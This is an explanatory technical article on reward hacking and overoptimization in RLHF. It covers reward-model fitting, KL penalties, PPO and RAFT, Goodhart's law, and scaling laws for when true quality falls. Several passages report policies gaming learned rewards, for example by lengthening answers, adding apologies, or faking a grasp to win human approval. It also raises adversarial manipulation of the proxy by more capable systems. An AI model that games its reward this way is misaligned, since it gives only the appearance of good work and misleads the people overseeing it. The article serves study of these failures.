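# Reward hacking of learned reward models in PPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT)

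## How a language model is trained on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes language models on human judgements about which answers are better. People cannot grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then grades the rest. Some of its grades are wrong, and training a language model to get high grades tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when the grades rise because of these errors and the answers get no better.

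Much of the early work on RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the language model in proportion to the grades. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler alternative, Reward rAnked FineTuning, which uses the grades only to pick the best of several answers. Both algorithms use the same kind of learned reward, and most potential problems start with how developers make it.

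### From text predictor to policy

Pretraining on web text teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but does not by itself teach it to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

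Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first of those stages. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-token training on them, counting only the errors on the response. In the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, this stage uses about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert. The resulting model can follow instructions, and reinforcement learning starts from it.

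At this stage, the model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which they use only to measure how far the policy has moved.

### Collecting comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model one response to imitate for each prompt. It does not show the model which of two decent responses is better, or what to avoid. To provide this information, annotators read several responses to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer.

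HH-RLHF, the dataset Dong and colleagues used, holds about 112,000 training examples of this kind. In one, a user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The annotator chose a response that suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and appreciates the effort, and rejected one that asks whether the user has considered "more harmonious interactions". Nobody wrote a rule that ranks the first response above the second, and writing one would be hard. Comparisons are attractive because people can make them reliably enough in cases where they could not specify what they want.

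InstructGPT's developers had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward-modelling set covered 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The developers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their loss.

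### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear layer. This layer takes the network's internal state at the last token of the response as input and outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$.

The data consist of wins and losses, though, and no annotator ever supplied a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, connects the two. It gives each contestant a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that the first beats the second at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and dividing through by $e^{r_1}$ gives

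$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores one response at 2.0 and another at 1.0. The gap is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is $1/1.37$, or 73%.

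Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss in the example is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the annotator agreed | Loss if the annotator disagreed |
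|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The strength of the correction from each pair equals the probability the network gave to the annotator making the opposite choice. This is 0.27 if the preferred response scored 1 point higher than the other, 0.02 if it scored 4 points higher, and 0.98 if it scored 4 points lower. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes on the training pairs most strongly. It corrects mistakes on responses that no annotator compared only through generalization.

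Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with about 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, and it reached 75.48% accuracy on held-out comparisons. So on roughly one pair in four, it gave the higher score to the response that the annotator had rejected. Some of these disagreements come from noise in the human labels, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many.

### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the predicted preference. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt, therefore fits the data exactly as well as $r(x,y)$.

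So if a cooking tip scores 4 and a piece of legal advice scores 1, that is no reason to think the tip is the better response. The general level of scores for each prompt is a by-product of training. Likewise, an average score over a set of prompts is meaningful only when compared with another average on the same prompts. If the average rises from 3.2 to 4.2, and the gain is the same on every prompt, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the new responses to the old ones 73% of the time.

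### One decision, one source of reward

Reinforcement learning normally involves a sequence of decisions. In CartPole, a textbook exercise, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each push changes the position of the cart and the pole, and the program chooses its next push based on the new position. It receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up.

In standard RLHF, each episode has a single step. The prompt is the situation, and the complete response is the action. The episode ends after the response receives one score, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-step task a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

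The reward also comes from a different source. In CartPole, the simulated physics determine whether the pole has fallen. In RLHF, a learned reward model produces the score $r(x,y)$, which is the only information about quality that reaches the policy. If a false response scores 5 and a true one scores 4, training favors the false response, and no later event in the episode corrects this.

The policy with the highest possible expected score, as Dong and colleagues write, gives probability 1 to the highest-scoring response to each prompt and 0 to every other response. Among all possible strings of text, the highest-scoring one could easily be unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers don't want that policy, so they add a second term to the objective.

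### The KL penalty

The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

To estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, one draws many responses from the policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each is under the policy than under the reference model, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If only two responses were possible, and the reference model produced each half of the time while the policy produced one of them 90% of the time, the divergence would be 0.37 nats. If the policy always gave the same response, and the reference model gave that response one time in a thousand, the divergence would be 6.9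 nats.

Dong and colleagues point out that, with the two distributions in this order, the penalty discourages the policy from giving much probability to responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce, and rules out responses that are impossible under the reference model. The penalty would not do this if the order were reversed.

The full objective is the expected score minus the divergence times a coefficient $\beta$:

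$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Deducting $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the score of each sampled response is an equivalent way to apply the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.46 points. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to reach a higher score.

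This objective has an exact solution, which shows how much depends on $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The arbitrary level $c(x)$ cancels, and one extra point of score multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This factor is the same whether the extra point reflects a better response or an error in the reward model. A real training run stops well short of the exact solution, but it moves in that direction. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the higher scores reflect better responses.

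### PPO and RAFT

PPO samples a response from the policy, subtracts the KL penalty from its score, and compares the result with the prediction of another network, the value model. The difference is the advantage. The update makes the sampled tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to its size. A clipping rule keeps each update small by removing the incentive to move any token's probability beyond a fixed band around its previous value. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in full.

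RAFT samples $K$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, fine-tunes the policy on the kept responses as in SFT, and repeats the process with the improved policy. The KL deduction is optional. The selection depends only on how the responses rank, so if four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, RAFT keeps the last, and it would still do so if that response had scored 1.0. Under PPO, the same change would reduce the top response's advantage from 1.85 to 0.35 if the value model predicted the average of the four scores each time.

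### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

Suppose a telephone company wants its support staff to solve callers' problems, and pays them according to the rating each caller gives at the end of a call. It uses ratings because they are cheap to collect and are usually higher when the problem is solved. Researchers would call the rating the proxy reward, the quantity that the process optimizes, and solved problems the gold reward, the quantity that the proxy stands for.

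At first the staff try harder, and both the ratings and the number of problems solved go up. Then someone notices that callers give top marks to anyone who offers them a ten-euro credit, whether or not the line works afterwards. Handing out credits to raise the rating is reward hacking. It may not do visible harm straight away, since the staff may still be getting better at repairs. Overoptimization is the later stage, when credits take the place of repairs and fewer callers get their problem solved while the ratings stay high or climb further. Reward hacking can start well before overoptimization, and an observer who sees only the ratings will notice neither.

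For a language model, the proxy reward is the reward model's score. The counterpart of the ten-euro credit is a spurious feature, a property such as length or an emoji that raises the score without making the response better. The gold reward is what people would think of a response after reading it carefully, which is too expensive to measure continuously during a run. Experimenters often use a larger reward model in place of human judgment, so they can plot both rewards throughout training.

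### The place of learned rewards in 2026

When a program can check a result, by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests, developers now commonly use that program to set the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Learned rewards are used for work that no program can check, such as open-ended conversation. The technical reports *GLM-5* (2026) and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describe training that uses both kinds of reward. Reward models that give a single score have become less common for work that programs can't check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces them with a generative reward model, which is a language model that evaluates responses using a rubric, a written list of criteria.

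Opinions differ on how much this helps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, cites several studies for the claim that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Lambert finds that generative models still tend to score lower than Bradley–Terry models on tests of reward model accuracy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend the reward signal to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the grader applying them. A rubric score is also still a proxy. In the experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against weak graders kept gaining reward from those graders while their reward from a separate reference panel levelled off, and exploitation grew during training. The panel's reward did not collapse, so this is a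 case of reward hacking without clear overoptimization.

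## Why a learned reward function is a flawed training environment

In chess, the rules define checkmate as a win, so a program that finds a strange route to checkmate has still won. A game's score can still be a poor measure of what its designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a racing game in which a boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, although it did earn the points it received.

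A reward model's score is an estimate of how people would judge a response, so it can be wrong about the very thing it measures. When a policy finds a strange route to a high score, it may have found an unusually good response or a mistake in the reward model. The argument that training will find the mistakes has four steps:

1. Developers fit the reward model to a finite number of comparisons.
2. Those comparisons cover responses from earlier policies.
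3. A low average error on such responses permits large errors on others.
4. Training moves the policy towards high estimates, and so towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### A finite number of noisy comparisons

Every label is partly random. If one response's true reward is 1 point higher than another's, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators pick the worse response 27% of the time. Over a hundred comparisons of the same kind, these errors almost always average out. But if a kind of response appears only once in the dataset, there is a 27% chance that the reward model's only evidence about it is a wrong label.

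*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that one such label can make the trained policy substantially worse. Its example has three possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The data cover the best response well and include a single sample of a poor one. With a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%, the trained policy ends up more than 0.15 below the best policy available. The proof concerns methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it doesn't carry over directly to PPO or RAFT, although the labels used there have the same noise.

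More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on how far the gold reward can rise when everything known about quality comes from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, the maximum gain is $4.9\sigma$ with 100,000 comparisons and $5.8\sigma$ with 10 million, an increase of 17% for a hundred times as much data.

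The derivation assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another. This is too pessimistic, since a real reward model can generalize from one cooking tip to the next. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

### Responses from earlier policies

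Annotators can only compare responses that already exist. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones it was fitted to. The annotated data are then *off-policy*, meaning that a different policy generated them, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that this mismatch can degrade performance.

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective illustrates how large the mismatch can become. Suppose the reference model gives a certain type of response once in a thousand tries, and this type scores 1 point more than everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes up 96% of the optimized policy's responses, but a dataset with two responses per prompt would seldom contain an example of it for any particular prompt.

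Developers can change this common practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls it preferable to collect new human comparisons periodically and train a new reward model on them. Even then, the comparisons become outdated as the policy changes between rounds.

### A small average error can become a large one

In this example, the same rare type of response is bad. It deserves a score of −1, but the reward model gives it +1. The reward model correctly scores the other 999 out of every 1,000 responses from the reference model at 0. The table shows how this one error affects the exact solution for three penalty coefficients.

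| Policy | Share of overrated responses | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Optimized, β = 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Optimized, β = 0.2 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Optimized, β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 | −0.96 | 1.9 |

The reward model is the same in every row, so the almost thousandfold growth in average error comes entirely from the change in the mix of responses. A test on the reference model's responses would have shown almost no error.

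*CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards computed from images for training robots, credits Fluri and colleagues with the general result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret is how far a trained policy falls short of the best one it could have become. *CriticHack* also reports a real case of the pattern in the table. A visual reward model's aggregate accuracy hid its failures on one subset of outcomes, and optimization made those outcomes more common.

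### Optimization finds overestimates

Gao and colleagues give the results of one search for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model generated many answers, a small reward model of 12 million parameters chose among them, and a much larger one supplied the gold scores. The best of the first 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of the first 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The wider search had found an answer with a larger error in its favour, which displaced the correct one. With 30,000 answers, the small model chose a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues note that results for single questions are much messier than averages over many, so the riddle only illustrates the mechanism.

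Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out in such a search, because it selects overrated responses and passes over underrated ones. Underestimates can still do harm if the policy was already giving a good response that the reward model underrates, because training then moves the policy away from it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen too.

PPO and RAFT both learn from responses that the policy has sampled, so a string of gibberish with an enormous score has no effect on training if the policy never produces it. The reward model's errors matter when it overrates something that the policy already does occasionally, or could reach through a series of smaller changes that each raise the score.

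For the exact solution, a short calculation shows when the gold reward falls. Write $g$ for the gold reward, $r$ for the proxy reward and $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization. Differentiating the expected gold reward for a prompt gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r).$$

So the gold reward rises while the two scores are positively correlated across the policy's current responses, and falls once they are negatively correlated. In the table above, the correlation is negative from the start, so the gold reward falls immediately. More often, the scores agree at first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy but can lose that correlation during optimization, leaving the true reward lower than before training.

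### Why no imperfect reward is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that are incomplete but harmless and found that almost none exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies by value in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the second robot. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a robot that is worse for the owner can no longer score higher than a better one, as long as every robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

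Hacking becomes possible again if robots can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, has a proxy value of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that can randomize, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

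A language model is a policy that randomizes, so the theorem sets a demanding standard for reward models. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still not meet it. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always gives the middle response has a gold reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives the best and worst responses equally often averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

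This result shows that hacking is possible, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They also describe their definition as arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition from later work, which counts a reasonably well-correlated proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the example with three responses would not be hackable under this definition, because the policy that maximizes it always gives the best response.

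### Random error and the shrinkage formula

The harm an error does depends on its kind. Gao and colleagues classify errors using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They adopt Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) division of the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random error. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$, where the gold score $X$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $Z$ is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. We want to find the expected gold score of a response whose proxy score is $c$.

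Let $a = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ and consider the quantity $X - a\hat{X}$. Its covariance with the proxy score is

$$\text{Cov}(X - a\hat{X},\, \hat{X}) = \sigma^2 - a(\sigma^2 + \tau^2) = 0.$$

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the proxy score therefore reveals nothing about $X - a\hat{X}$, whose expected value stays at $\mu - a\mu$. Adding $ac$ back gives the formula:

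$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = c] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(c - \mu).$$

With a mean of 0, a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the gold score accounts for 2/3 of the proxy score's variance. A response with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected gold score of 2, and the remaining point is, on average, noise. Selecting for a high proxy score therefore partly selects for luck. Students with the top marks in one exam tend to do slightly worse in the next for the same reason.

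The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected gold score. A very noisy reward model slows progress but does not reverse it. If the noise variance were 4, each extra point of proxy score would add only 0.2 points to the expected gold score. In experiments, however, the gold score eventually falls, and Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law is involved.

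Rare, large noise can break the assumptions. Suppose that, in the example above, the reward model also adds 10 points to one response in a thousand at random. A proxy score of 3 still predicts a gold score of 2. But a response with a proxy score of 10 almost certainly received the extra points, and its expected gold score is about 0, which is no better than average. A search that settles on scores near 10 would therefore lose the whole gain.

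### Errors that can lower the gold reward

*Extremal Goodhart* is failure outside the training distribution. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Training the policy then lengthens its answers beyond anything in the data, to a point where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues have seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason the gold reward falls in their experiments, but they infer this from the shape of their curves and didn't isolate it as a cause.

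Many spurious features, including length, fall under *causal Goodhart*. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length instead of information. Making an answer longer then raises its score without adding information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Gao and colleagues expect causal errors to look much like random noise in their experiments, because the policy wastes effort on a feature that has no effect. A policy that takes such a feature far enough can also make responses worse, for example by filling them with apologies that leave little room for an answer.

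In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and cautioned that the trends they measured may not hold for systems that can.

Two further flaws don't fit the four forms well. The first is wrong gaps between scores, as in the example where the reward model ranked three responses correctly. Gao and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their gold model always marked the better response as preferred, however small the difference, so the labels didn't show how much better it was, and they had to rescale the reward models' scores afterwards. When the order is right for every prompt, the covariance in the derivative above can't be negative, so the exact solution never loses gold reward. But a real network uses one set of weights for all prompts, and inflated gaps on one kind of prompt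 can change those weights in a way that makes other responses worse.

Labels can also miss what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human judges approved, so even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded the trick. Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect this flaw because they treat the gold model's labels as the truth, even when they are wrong. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge, the correct answer, at 0.48. Asking people to evaluate the finished policy may not reveal the flaw either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, both tend to fail in the same places.

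### Whether better reward models solve the problem

If random noise were the only flaw in reward models, better models would largely solve the problem, and developers could simply choose one with high benchmark accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) shows that, in this case, accuracy and the fraction in the shrinkage formula determine each other. For example, a fraction of 2/3 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%.

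Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and compared its gain in gold reward with the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The effect of heavy optimization also depended on the gold model. The gold reward barely declined with one gold model, whichever proxy they used, but declined noticeably with another for nearly all proxies.

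Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. The results are compatible because Gao and colleagues used only one gold model, while the sharpest contrast in the other study appeared when the gold model changed. In real training, the gold reward is human judgement, and developers don't know in advance whether reward models with the same loss will be equally robust.

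How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimization also depends on which comparisons are used to measure it. Wen and colleagues found that testing on responses from the model they were about to optimize didn't consistently improve the predictions, although they had expected it to. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative tests paired a high-ranking response with a middling one, while for best-of-n sampling, pairing a middling response with a poor one worked better. They attribute this difference to PPO optimizing harder and so depending more on the scores of responses near the top.

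Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran a larger test with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, where benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. Low scores identified the weakest models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. When the reward model and the policy had different starting points, PPO often failed to improve the policy even with a top-scoring reward model. An example is a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and a policy that started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

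Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This is a sensible way to measure how good a policy can get, but it leaves out any later part of the run in which overoptimization would appear. Their results show that reward model accuracy is a limited guide to PPO performance, but they don't show how well it predicts robustness to overoptimization.

Even an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the spread of scores among the responses that a policy is likely to give. A reward model that scores four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 may rank them perfectly, but the scores differ so little that PPO learns slowly from them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power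 $-1/3$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. In their experiments, training on a proxy with a larger spread sometimes gave better results than training on the gold reward itself. The same reward model can also produce a wide spread for one policy and a narrow one for another, which may partly explain why reward models that didn't share the policy's starting point did so badly in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues.

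More accurate reward models are still worth having. Malik and colleagues call accuracy a prerequisite for good RLHF training. They advise developers to follow a high-scoring reward model's recipe and train their own version to match their policy, rather than download the finished model. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy itself before deployment.

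## How far optimization can go before true quality falls

Developers who train on a flawed reward need to know how far they can optimize it before true quality starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring true quality, called the gold reward, throughout optimization, which would take many human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human annotators, and later studies have copied their design.

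### A reward model in place of annotators

The gold reward came from InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller proxies because they did little better than chance.

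They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. PPO changed the policy's weights, with a KL penalty in only one set of runs. Best-of-n sampling kept the weights fixed and returned whichever of n responses had the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues scored the results with the gold model but did not optimize against it. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's average response.

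The gold model and the proxies were similar networks, so they may have shared errors that the experiment would not reveal. In a real run, with people as the judges, true quality could therefore start to fall sooner than in these curves.

### The distance best-of-n travels

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated it with a formula. Rank all the responses the policy might give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given response. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

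$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The distance depends only on $n$, not on the reward model. It is 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 2.5 for 32 and 5.9 for 1,000. With 60,000 samples, the most Gao and colleagues used, best-of-n is still only 10 nats from its starting point.

The derivation assumes that the policy almost never gives the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. The divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and grows without limit.

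The formula is close to the true distance when $n$ times the probability of the chosen response is small. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition. Answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?" don't, and in that case Beirami and colleagues found that the formula overstated the distance noticeably at about 20 samples. Curves that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is. The same bound applies to the filtered dataset in one round of RAFT, which is at most 1.2 nats from the policy that generated it if K is 8.

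### Two laws for the gold reward

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If two normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and means that are $\delta$ apart, their divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so doubling the shift quadruples it. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted the gold reward $R$ against $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and found that two simple formulas fitted their curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

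The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises early on, and $b$ sets how strongly it falls off as the distance $d$ grows. Both values depend on the algorithm and the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $b$ to responses unlike the reward model's training data. Random error instead makes $a$ smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, which is roughly linear in $d$.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is $a - 2bd$, which is zero when $d = a/(2b)$. For PPO, it is $a - b\log d - b$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these distances into the laws gives the height of each peak.

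| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With illustrative values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.15$ for best-of-n, which don't come from the experiments, true quality peaks at $d = 2$. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples to reach.

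| Samples | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping at 32 samples gives 95% of the maximum gain with about a fifth of the samples needed to reach the peak. For any $a$ and $b$, best-of-n has 75% of its maximum gain at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the peak KL, and the PPO law gives 85% there. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain. Going too far does more harm under best-of-n, which has lost its whole gain at twice the peak distance, while PPO still has 61% of its maximum.

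For PPO, take the illustrative values $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold reward peaks at 0.90 when $d = e^{1.5} = 4.5$, which corresponds to 20 nats. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it shift the peak substantially. With $b = 0.18$, the peak would be at 35 nats. A developer who estimated $b$ from the early part of a run and was off by 10% could badly misjudge when to stop.

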